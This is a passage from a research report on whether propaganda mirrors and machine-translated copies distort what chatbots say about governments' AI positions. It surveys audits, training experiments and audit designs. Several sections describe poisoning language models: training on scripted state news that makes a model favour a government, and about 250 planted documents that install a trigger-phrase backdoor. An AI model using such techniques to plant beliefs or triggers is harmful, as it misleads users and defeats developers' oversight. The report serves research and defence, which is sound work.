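They argue that the links appeared because of data voids, which are questions that few reliable pages cover, so a search returns unreliable ones. Three of their questions were about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard, and five were about details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

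| Type of question | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues reason that if Pravda had influenced chatbots broadly, its links would have appeared for every type of question. They also point out that the network translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media have covered it, which doesn't look like a plan to fill particular gaps in coverage.

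The pattern supports the explanation that Pravda links surface because of data voids. It is weaker evidence against deliberate seeding, because a network that translates everything will fill gaps without choosing them. A model may also have learned from Pravda in training even if it doesn't link to it. Gemini never cited Pravda but gave about 14 of the 21 false answers. Those errors could have come from training, other websites or invention, and Alyukov and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

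The effective sample is also smaller than 416. Three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answers when a question was repeated, so the repeats added little information. The study covered only 52 combinations of chatbot and question, and Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 Pravda links.

Several differences could explain the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard tested only stories that Pravda had spread, while Alyukov and colleagues included familiar ones. Their prompts also asked for a yes-or-no answer, an explanation and a list of sources, which may have led to more careful answers. They accuse NewsGuard of using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters and of publishing neither its full set of questions nor its marking scheme, without which nobody outside the company can check the 33% figure.

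Results also depend on which chatbots are tested. In a later NewsGuard test, reported by the Ukrainian technology site Mezha, error rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, which Alyukov and colleagues did not test. Their four chatbots may also have done better because NewsGuard's report had been out for almost seven weeks, long enough for companies to block some sites and for corrections to appear online in news coverage. Alyukov and colleagues don't give a separate rate of false answers for NewsGuard's five questions, which would allow the closest comparison.

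The two sides agree more than their headlines suggest. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) also explains how propagandists exploit gaps in online information. Both accounts imply that a chatbot is most vulnerable where reliable pages are scarce. The two sides disagree about how much of the problem to blame on the propagandists.

### Later audits

An audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, suggests that Pravda is a small part of what chatbots cite. For *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the institute put 300 queries about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of the answers, but only two links led to Pravda. The rate rose from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for those that demanded material for a pro-Russian view. In reply to Italian, Spanish and German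 prompts, ChatGPT cited an English RT article from an Azerbaijani site that had reposted it, which blocking RT's own address would not have prevented.

In a 2026 audit, the British think tank Demos tested five models in English, German and French on 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake Russian human rights group under EU and US sanctions. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of answers treated the claims as legitimate or endorsed them, and 52% rejected them in some way. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was never part of the public ChatGPT, and Mistral that its raw model differs from its finished product.

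NewsGuard worked with the American broadcaster NPR on the closest thing to a repeat of its 2025 audit. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers took 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025. They asked six chatbots with web access one neutral and one leading question about each story, in English. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of conventional search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did worse than both.

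| Audit | Material tested | Chatbots or models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from Pravda | 10 | 33.5% repeated, 48.2% debunked |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, some on familiar claims | 4 | 5% supported a false claim |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions in five languages | 4 | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources |
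| Nilsson-Julien on Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | 5 | 16.6% served the propaganda, 52% rejected it |
| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 recent false stories | 6 | About 75% debunked |

Only the NewsGuard and NPR rows use similar measures. The share of stories that chatbots debunked rose from 48% in NewsGuard's test to about 75% in NPR's, even though NPR counted muddled answers as failures. Chatbots have probably improved, but NPR used different stories and fewer chatbots, and it left out Pi and Perplexity, which had done badly in NewsGuard's later 2025 test. Google told NPR that such questions are rare and do not represent normal use, so none of these percentages measures how often an ordinary user encounters propaganda.

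The NPR article also supports the data-void explanation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers Claude got wrong than in those it got right. However, links don't always show what shaped an answer. NPR cites research that found about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the sources the summaries cited.

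### AI policy as a data void

None of the investigations of Pravda, Glassbridge or Doppelgänger described here includes an example of a statement on AI governance. This is weak evidence that the networks carry no such statements, because the investigators were looking for propaganda about wars, territory and political leaders. Pravda's software reposts TASS and RIA Novosti in bulk, so it has very likely picked up reports on Russian AI policy. Glassbridge's sites copy Global Times, which regularly covers Chinese AI policy, so they may have copied some of that coverage. Both points are inferences from the networks' sources, and nobody has shown that either network has changed a language model's answer about a government's position on AI.

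This kind of distortion is less likely to affect China's main statements, because searches can return good pages, such as the full texts of Xi's speech. A search for a small country's AI policy is far more likely to run into a data void. The government may have published only one document and never translated it. Foreign newspapers have little reason to report on it, and the only English text may be a machine translation, as it was for most of the non-English policies that Le and colleagues collected.

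Spam networks could affect what chatbots say about Armenia's views on AI. Between April and the autumn of 2025, NewsGuard (2025) counted 18 false claims against Armenia's government from Russian propaganda, and chatbots repeated some of them. The Pravda network has had a Russian-language site aimed at the country since 2024. Someone might ask a chatbot whether Armenia would support a limit on training advanced AI. If the government has addressed the question only once, in Armenian, the only other page on the subject might be a Russian agency's paraphrase, reposted by Pravda.

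Alyukov and colleagues list three conditions for a false claim to reach a user: a very specific question, a poorly covered topic and a failure of the chatbot's safeguards. Questions about a small country's AI policy often meet the first two. The safeguards may also help less than they do with war propaganda, because fact-checkers are unlikely to write about the words "in principle" being dropped from an Armenian ministry's text. Chatbots can reject a story about a bombed monastery partly because journalists have already debunked it, and Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks in the training data greatly improve answers.

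Chatbots have one advantage over a person with a search engine because they can read the original. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about cases in which the only page debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish and the chatbot found it. A chatbot could answer correctly from the Armenian document if its search returned it and the model read Armenian well.

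Researchers could test all this directly. They could search CheckFirst's database of Pravda articles for those that mention AI laws or the risks of AI, then use Common Crawl's public index to find which of those its crawler had saved. They would have to open the saved pages to check that they contain text, because Glassbridge's were empty, and then look for that text in an open corpus such as HPLT 3.0. Finally, they could ask several chatbots about the same policies, with web search on and off, and compare the answers with the governments' original documents.

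## Testing whether copied text changes what a model says

To show that a training text affects a model's answers, a researcher must compare two models that differ only in whether they trained on that text. Outsiders cannot do this with the leading commercial models, so the best evidence comes from open models, which anyone can download and train further.

The experiments in this section used Chinese political news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and facts about invented people and organisations. None used AI policy documents, so applying their results to AI policy requires inference.

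### What commercial models have memorised

DFRLab did not report a success rate for its memorisation test of Llama, but Waight and colleagues report one for commercial models in the second of their six studies. They used a statistical method to pick 1,000 sequences of 20 words that are typical of Chinese state-coordinated media, and 1,000 typical of other Chinese pages in CulturaX. They then gave five models the first ten words of each sequence.

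Waight and colleagues counted a completion as memorised if it was close to the real ending. They measured this by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They accepted anything below 0.4 on a scale where 0 is an exact copy, so that a different comma would not rule out a match. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases, and they completed the ordinary phrases no more often.

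Memorisation is a better explanation than guessing for how the models completed state-media phrases. Waight and colleagues looked at how the same ten-word openings continue in about 9.5 million Chinese web pages. Of the ordinary openings, 44% had only one continuation, compared with 6% of the state-media openings. The state-media phrases were therefore harder to guess, even though official language is full of stock expressions.

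The researchers chose phrases because a model would be likely to memorise them, so the rate is not the share of all state media that a model remembers. Like DFRLab's test, the rate cannot show which page a phrase came from or whether the text affects the model's answers.

### Training a model on state media

The third study tests influence directly, through continued pretraining, which is further training of a finished model on chosen documents. Waight and colleagues started from Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese text and probably almost no Chinese state-coordinated media. They trained three copies of it on different Chinese texts:

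- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- random web pages from CulturaX without state-coordinated wording, matched by length only

The second and third sets are the controls. If Chinese text in general makes a model friendlier to the Chinese government, the web pages should too. If news about Chinese politics in general does, the unscripted articles should have as much effect as the scripted ones.

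The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples and saved a version after every 6,400. They then briefly trained every version on the same mostly English instructions so that it could answer questions, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and judged which was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra training had no effect, each model's answer would be chosen about half the time.

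After only 6,400 scripted examples, the further-trained model won almost 80% of the comparisons. All three kinds of text raised its win rate, but scripted news raised it most.

| Further training | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Random Chinese web pages | Yes |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a "hybrid" political system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

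The 80% figure is a share of comparisons, so a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a complete reversal. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect. Answers about other countries changed much less, which suggests that the training had not simply made the model more positive about everything.

Training on Chinese text also changed the model's English answers, though less than its Chinese ones. Among the other languages tested, the effect of scripted news was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. These three share progressively fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training articles. A Chinese-language mirror could therefore affect the answers an English speaker reads, but this experiment suggests the effect would be weaker than in Chinese.

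Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions, including the spillover into other languages. When they translated the instruction examples into Chinese, the gap between the original model and the further-trained ones shrank. Commercial developers do far more instruction training, in many languages, so their products may be less susceptible, but this is a guess because nobody outside the companies can test it.

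The largest difference from commercial training is timing. The researchers trained the model on the news articles near the end of its training, and models tend to retain late material better and to overwrite what they learned earlier. In ordinary pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of tokens. The researchers also used LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added parameters. They present the result as a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training. Their audits found that commercial models were more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English, which fits the explanation but cannot isolate the cause.

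Two further gaps matter for AI policy. The experiment varied the content of the articles, not how often each one appeared or who had translated it, so it tests the effect of state media rather than of copying. It also measured how favourable the answers were, not how accurate. When asked about Chinese local elections, the copy of the model trained on random web pages replied that China has a multi-party electoral system. GPT-4o judged only how favourable that answer was, whereas it would be marked wrong against an answer key.

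A newer experiment comes closer to comparing two versions of the same text. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports what happened when Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, was trained further on matched political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's Grok writes. In debates, the original model came to agree more readily with left-wing users. It still did so after training on Wikipedia, but after training on Grokipedia it favoured right-wing users, especially those on the radical right. Everything else stayed the same, so the choice of encyclopedia caused the change. However, the experiment measured which users the model agreed with, not what it said about any government.

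### Conflicting pages in a prompt

A search may return a ministry's own page and two copies of an anonymous post that contradicts it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on conflicts of this kind. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about invented subjects such as people, buildings and products. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between them.

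The researchers measured a source's influence by comparing the probability of each answer with and without the source's name on the tables. The models generally favoured a government agency over a newspaper, and both over a private individual or a social media user. But when one social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's.

| How the claim against the government's table appeared | Average shift towards it, in percentage points |
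|---|---|
| Same table twice, from one social media user | 30 |
| Same table twice, from two users | 34 |
| One table, credited to both users | 6 |

In the last case, the models still favored the government, even though two users disagreed with it. Repetition of the text mattered much more than the number of people behind it. The models also usually preferred a repeated table with no source to a single table with a named source. A ministry is in a similar position when its statement competes with several mirrors that have dropped its name. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original preference. Schuster and colleagues had more success with further training.

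The repeated tables were identical, but retranslated copies make the same claim in different words and might have a weaker effect. The models also had to choose between two answers, although most rarely abstained when the researchers let them.

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) used texts that look more like web pages. They had GPT-4o write about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica to fan fiction. The least trustworthy were rambling, conspiratorial texts with no named source. Every prompt warned the model to disregard unreliable sources. The table shows how often three of the models failed when one of these least trustworthy texts was among the documents.

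| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only the unattributed text has the answer | 99% | 47% | 100% |
| Give Britannica's answer when the unattributed text contradicts it | 11% | 3% | 2% |
| Write a summary without using the unattributed text's claim | 21% | 8% | 42% |

No model always relied on the trustworthy source. But o3, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers), nearly always chose Britannica when it had both sources, and failed completely when it had only the bad one. A chatbot answering a question in a data void, such as the imagined one about Armenia's AI policy, would also have only the bad source.

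When asked, the models could usually identify the better source, but their answers did not consistently reflect this. Gemini's reasoning stated that fan fiction is not a factual source, yet its summary included a grant programme from the story.

Pairs of real news articles were harder, probably because reliable and unreliable reports look alike. GPT-4o failed 29% of the time and Gemini 24% when one article came from Reuters and the other from a site that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable. Most of Gemini's failures were replies of "I don't know", which counted as wrong. Answers that gave both versions also counted as wrong, although they might be the most useful replies to a disputed policy question.

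Both studies placed the documents in the prompt, so they are evidence about retrieval, not training. They also tested old models, and newer ones may weigh sources better.

### Conflicting texts in training

During training, a model rarely sees two conflicting documents side by side. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that it also usually sees documents without a web address or other record of their origin. It therefore has to learn mostly from style which sources to trust.

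Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution, as a share of that solution and all the wrong ones that the error-generating software could have produced:

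share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)).

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of the four models in the main test, with 86 million parameters, scored 59%, so it had partly filtered out the mistakes. When every wrong solution followed the same false rule, the four models scored between 44% and 49%, so they did not favor correct solutions. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

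If models learn from policy text as they do from mathematics, which is a large assumption, consistent translation errors would be the most harmful. A model could learn a rule from five translators who all write "security" for *anquan*, but would learn little from the errors of five who each garble a different clause. A 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which Krestnikov cites, showed that about 250 planted documents can teach models of very different sizes to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. That is a narrow behaviour, and the result does not show that 250 documents could change a model's account of what a government thinks.

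Contradictory text can also make a model less certain of its answer. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, continued the pretraining of four models on short biographies of invented people. Of these people, 1,000 had two biographies that disagreed, for example about which university they attended. A model trained on only one version grew steadily more confident as it processed a question, while a model trained on both became less certain in its last few layers, where the two answers competed. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) used false information that contradicted facts the model had already learned, such as the capital of Germany. Training on it only partly overwrote the true answers, and the model's answer depended on the prompt. A test of policy knowledge should therefore include several wordings of each question.

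Official translations may have some advantage over machine-translated copies. Pham and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found models biased towards formal, well-written text with fewer spelling errors. That bias would favour the official English of Xi's speech over Webull's "100 gardens of civilizations", but not over a mistranslation that reads smoothly.

Naming the source may help more. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes an experiment in which two invented news outlets disagreed about what various chatbots do. Other training examples agreed more often with one of the outlets, and the model learned to give that outlet's answers. This was possible only because each claim came with the outlet's name. A mirror that removes the ministry's name removes the information a model would need to learn in this way.

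It is less clear how much repetition matters in training. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts into pretraining at intervals. The model learned a little from each exposure and then gradually forgot, so a claim that keeps reappearing should have an advantage over one that appears once. But the paper also notes that researchers still disagree about the effect of repeating data and about whether paraphrases help a model learn. Krestnikov trained some models on two or four wrong solutions for every correct one, but the added solutions contained random errors, not copies of a single error. The most important case for policy texts is one accurate document against many copies of the same inaccurate one, and it needs a separate test.

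### Translated text as training data

Developers already train models on machine-translated text, and Kunz (2026) measured some of the consequences in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*. Translationese means the features that distinguish translated text from text originally written in the language. Kunz trained small models, with 125 million parameters each, on web pages that Google's Gemma 3 had translated into English from 24 languages, and trained others on the same amount of original English.

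None of the models trained on translations predicted ordinary English text as well as those trained on original English. The gap was smaller for languages that Gemma translated better. With a gigabyte of training text, the models trained on translations also did worse on a grammar test, which checks whether a model gives the correct sentence in a pair a higher probability than the faulty one. The model trained on translations from Swedish scored 74%, about one or two points below the one trained on original English, while the one trained on translations from Javanese scored 69%. Models trained on translations from similar languages also predicted each other's training text better. Kunz concludes that each source language leaves its own "dialect" in the English.

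These findings concern grammar and style, not beliefs. A model could describe a ministry's position correctly or incorrectly whether or not its English sounds natural. Kunz notes that translated pages carry over the content of their originals, but did not study what the models learned from that content. The 24 languages also do not include Chinese or Russian.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train copies of one open model on different versions of the same policy documents, then mark their answers against the answer key. Existing methods are enough for this. The base model's training should have ended before the documents came out, so that its training data cannot already include them.

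The researchers should make the machine translations themselves, from complete originals. Webull's version of Xi's speech would be unsuitable because it comes from a shortened news report, so any difference in what the model says could be due to the cuts instead of the translation.

| Copy of the model | Policy text in its further training |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Official | Official translation, once |
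| Machine | Machine translation, once |
| Machine, repeated | Machine translation, 20 times |
| Official, repeated | Official translation, 20 times |
| Mixed | Official translation once and machine translation 20 times |

The repeated official translation separates the effect of repetition from the effect of machine translation. The mixed copy is closest to the real web, where an accurate text often appears alongside many worse ones. All six versions should use the same total amount of training text, with general web pages making up the difference. Scattering the policy documents among those pages would reduce, but not remove, the timing problem in Waight and colleagues' experiment. Each version also needs several training runs, because the order of the documents can affect what a model remembers.

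Most questions about a speech would have the same answer whichever translation a model had read. The useful questions concern passages where the versions differ, and they should be sorted into three groups. The first covers errors in the machine translation, such as "We jointly oppose" where Xi said that countries should jointly oppose. The second covers places where the official translation departs from the original, such as its omission of "equal weight" for development and safety. The machine translation ought to do better on these. The third covers passages that both versions translate correctly. If a good modern machine translator made too few errors to test, the researchers could plant some, for instance by deleting "in principle", but this would make the test less realistic.

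The test needs many questions. With 100 in a group, scores of 60% and 70% would be hard to tell apart, because the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points. With 400, the margin falls to between six and seven points. One speech can't provide enough questions, so the test would need dozens of documents, probably from several countries. A shortage of official translations may limit the test, since very few of the non-English policy documents that Le and colleagues collected had one.

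The copies of the model should answer several wordings of each question, in English and in the original language, without web search. Two people should then mark the answers without knowing which copy produced them. They should record whether an answer is wrong and, if so, whether it repeats the translation's mistake, because a model that has learned nothing from the translation will also make mistakes.

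| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Official scores no higher than control | The model learned too little from the documents, and the other comparisons are uninformative |
| Official and machine give the same answers, even where the translations differ | The translation errors did not carry over into answers |
| Machine repeats the translation's errors, but does as well as official elsewhere | Mistranslation changes what the model says about a position |
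| Machine does worse on all passages | Something more general about machine-translated text makes it harder to learn from |
| Machine, repeated makes more of the translation's errors than machine | Copying strengthens an error |
| Mixed follows the machine translation where the two differ | Many inaccurate copies can outweigh one accurate text |
| Mixed follows the official translation | The accurate text can survive being outnumbered |

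The first result is plausible, since *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* describes teaching a model specific new facts through continued pretraining as difficult. The groups of questions need separate scores because an average could mislead. Reading a machine translation twenty times would probably help a model learn the correctly translated passages as well as the wrong ones, so its average score might rise while it became more confident about the errors.

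Continued pretraining would still leave some doubt about whether the same thing happens when the documents appear early in training. Training six models from scratch would settle it but take far more compute. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) suggests a way to use less. It ran ten experiments within a single pretraining run, changing only 1.8% of the training text, and one of the ten taught the model about invented entities. Researchers could invent 60 countries, write AI policies for them in Chinese and assign ten countries to each row of the first table. One model would then learn some countries' positions from official translations and others' from repeated machine translations. Because the model would have no earlier knowledge of these countries, the test would better represent a small country with few web pages than China.

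## Auditing what models say about countries' AI views

Outsiders cannot run the experiment just described on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but they can ask these models about a country's position and compare the answers with what its government has said. Such an audit can show that a model gets the position wrong, but finding out why takes further comparisons.

Most of the audits below concern politics in general. One covers AI governance, but its questions are about statistics on countries, not their governments' positions.

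### The same question in two languages

A model tends to draw more on text in the language of the question. If Chinese state media influence a commercial model, its answers in Chinese should be more favorable to China's government than its answers in English. Waight and colleagues tested this in the last three of their six studies.

They began with human raters. GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system and 191 questions on other subjects, each in both languages. The team then translated one answer in each pair, so that the raters read both in the same language and did not know which came from the Chinese-language question. Nine research assistants who knew Chinese politics chose the answer that was more favourable to its subject. On China, they picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. On other subjects, they picked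 it 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

Using language models as judges allowed the team to compare more answers, so they asked four models 828 questions about six countries. On China, the judges rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

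The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with 952 real ones about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from shared ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same result. The team also sampled conversations in which Chinese-speaking users raised politics with ChatGPT. Users asked it to write something, such as a school essay, in half of these conversations, and asked for information or opinions in only 30%. An audit that uses only direct questions would miss the writing requests, which are more common.

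The sixth study covered 37 countries, including Armenia, Brazil and Vietnam, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Their national media probably supply much of the text about them in that language. Waight and colleagues asked nearly 5,000 questions about these countries and compared the answers in the local language with those in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the local-language answers tended to favour it. In the countries with the freest media, the answers in the two languages differed little or the local-language answers were less favourable.

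English-language coverage of repressive governments may be especially critical, which could produce the same pattern. The team therefore repeated the comparison with Spanish and Chinese in place of English, and the pattern held except for Claude Sonnet in the Chinese comparison. The finding is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways.

All these models are now old. The project website's *Model Audit* repeats the Chinese and English comparison on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. It uses a panel of six judges, whereas in the original study a GPT model judged the GPT answers and a Claude model judged the Claude answers. All nine models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English.

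The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer won 59% of the comparisons. That figure is misleading on its own because it doesn't measure how far the answers in both languages lean the same way. The model's English answers already praised China's political system, and a separate comparison found it the most pro-China model in both languages. The replication also dropped every question that a model had refused in either language. This removed 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, probably including the most sensitive ones.

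### Sixty issues from the news

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) gave models writing tasks instead of questions. They grouped 13,374 American and Chinese news articles by subject and chose 30 issues about each country. They combined the 60 issues with 100 templates, such as a request for a report outline, in three framings and two languages. This made 36,000 prompts for each of four models.

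A judge model sorted every response into one of six classes: only positive about the issue, mostly positive, neutral, mostly negative, only negative, or a refusal. The table gives the percentage that were only positive.

| Model | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.2 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.3 | 10.7 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 16.7 |
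| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.1 | 11.1 | 10.9 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-3 | 4.1 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 29.5 |

Switching to Chinese raised the share of purely positive responses by 10 to 23 percentage points on Chinese issues and by five to eight points on American issues, so part of the shift is not specific to China. Auditors who tested only Chinese issues would have attributed the whole rise to China. The two Chinese models also became more critical of the United States in Chinese, with negative responses rising from about 19% to 30%.

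Across all 60 issues, the language of the prompt made slightly more difference than whether the developer was American or Chinese. Language mattered most on Chinese issues, including China's push for technological self-reliance, the highlighted issue closest to AI policy.

### Favourable answers and accurate ones

These audits measured whether answers flattered a government, but a flattering answer can be accurate. If a model writes that China has wisely insisted on keeping AI under human control, "wisely" is praise, but the answer gets the position right because Xi did call for AI to remain "always under human control". An answer claiming in neutral language that no Chinese official body has ever mentioned loss of control would be wrong. Dropping "in principle" from a ministry's statement makes it more definite without making the ministry look better or worse, so a judge of favourability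 might not notice the change.

Waight and colleagues ran one small accuracy test, on childhood vaccination. They asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive each dose of a vaccine, and compared the answers with the national schedules. The models most often gave the American schedule. Even for doses where the country's own schedule was different, they gave the American age between 51% and 69% of the time. For these doses, GPT-4o was correct an estimated 8% of the time in a country that has 60% of its language's speakers, and 16.8% of the time in a country that has 98%.

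However, the question did not name a country, so a model asked in Croatian gave an age without being told that the question was about Croatia. The low scores therefore show which country's policy the models use by default, and the scores might have been much higher if the questions had said "in Croatia".

*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) reports the test closest to AI policy. Hung took 18 indicators from a database on AI in 227 countries, including the number of AI laws passed, whether a national AI strategy existed, and patent counts. Four open models answered questions about roughly 2,990 combinations of country, indicator and year, with each question worded three ways. A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the recorded value.

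Only 27.4% of the 35,880 responses were correct, and 71.8% gave a wrong number with apparent confidence. Fewer than one in 1,000 amounted to "I don't know." The best model, Mistral Large 3, gave confident wrong answers 61.2% of the time, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, did so 85.1% of the time. Accuracy also depended on wording, rising from 23.5% for a direct question to 31.7% for one about how the country compared with its region.

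Accuracy by theme was 42.2% on regulation and 1.8% on "safety", but the safety questions asked for the total computing power and size of the AI models released in a country. Almost nobody could answer those from memory, and they have nothing to do with a government's view of AI risk. The regulation score may be inflated. Many countries had probably passed no AI law in 2023, so a model that answered "zero" for all of them would often be right even if it had no information about them.

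Models scored higher on questions about African countries (35.1%) than on questions about European ones (24.4%), although they were presumably trained on less text about African countries. Hung suspects that the test's design caused this, partly because data on the hardest indicators, such as computing power, exist almost only for rich countries. A comparison between countries needs questions of similar difficulty for each.

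### The state of direct evidence

No published study appears to ask models what governments have said about AI risk and check the answers for accuracy, though existing work comes close in several ways.

Some studies ask models for their own opinions. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) told models to vote on United Nations resolutions without representing any country. A model could hold any view on either subject and still describe Brazil's position correctly.

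Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, included AI regulation among their 14 topics. They had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral texts on each topic in 16 languages, then measured where the neutral texts fell between the two sides. On AI regulation, that position varied about three times as much between languages as between models. This is evidence that language affects how models write about AI policy, but the texts were not about any particular government.

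Other studies test models' knowledge of governments, but on different subjects. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) tests whether models can predict how countries voted at the United Nations, and GPT-4o was right 82% of the time when each kind of vote counted equally. *PolicyLLM* (2026) tests how well models understand 721 Chinese and 603 American policies from official sites. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) reports how ten models did on professional exams in privacy and AI governance, which cover law and practice.

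| Study | Is it about AI? | Is it about particular governments or countries? | Does it mark accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues, studies 4 to 6 | No | Yes | No |
| Lim and Röttger | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | One topic in 14 | No | No |
| *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* | Yes | Only through their laws | Yes |
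| Hung | Yes | Yes, but statistics, not positions | Yes |

### Designing an audit of AI positions

The questions should come from the answer key. Each should name the country and, where it matters, a date: "As of October 2026, has an official Chinese body named loss of human control over AI as a risk?" Some of the correct answers must be "no" or "nothing on record"; otherwise, a model that always answers "yes" will score well. Adding a few writing tasks, such as a one-page briefing on a country's position, would reflect how people use these systems.

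Auditors should ask each question in several wordings and start a new conversation for each one. Amayuelas and colleagues found that 88% of the variation in their measure came from differences between prompts on the same topic, in the same language, to the same model. Auditors should also avoid limiting the length of the answers. Researchers at the Open Data Institute (ODI) found that chatbots answering questions about government services became less accurate when told to be brief.

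Each question should go to the model in English, in the country's own language and in at least one unrelated language, to reveal shifts like the general one Lim and Röttger found. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that asking and answering in the language of the subject matter raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on Korean items, 19 on Hindi and about 10 on Chinese and Japanese. The effect of language also depends on the model. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the votes it was asked about, while a Mistral model did so on 50.0%.

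A person should check every translated question, because the effect of a poor translation can be mistaken for an effect of language. Raters should read the answers in the original language. Waight and colleagues translated the answers in their study to hide the language from raters, which works for judging tone. In an audit of AI policy, however, translating an answer could turn "safety" into "security" and create the error the auditor is looking for.

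Auditors should run the full set of questions once with web search off and once with it on, to separate the effects of training and retrieval. Searches may well return state media. In a Forum AI study described in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), four chatbots cited state-controlled sources in 35% of their answers to foreign policy questions. Auditors should also save the links, the exact model version and the date, since companies change their products without notice.

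An audit should score different qualities of an answer separately. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics*, the Media and Journalism Research Center's study of eight chatbots in 15 countries, distinguishes between accuracy, balance, neutrality and tone. Four scores cover most of what can go wrong when a model describes a country's position on AI.

| Mark | What the marker checks | Example of an error |
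|---|---|---|
| Content | Did the government say this? | Framework 3.0 calls for slower AI development |
| Strength | Is it binding, firm or hedged, as in the original? | Framework 3.0 is a legal requirement |
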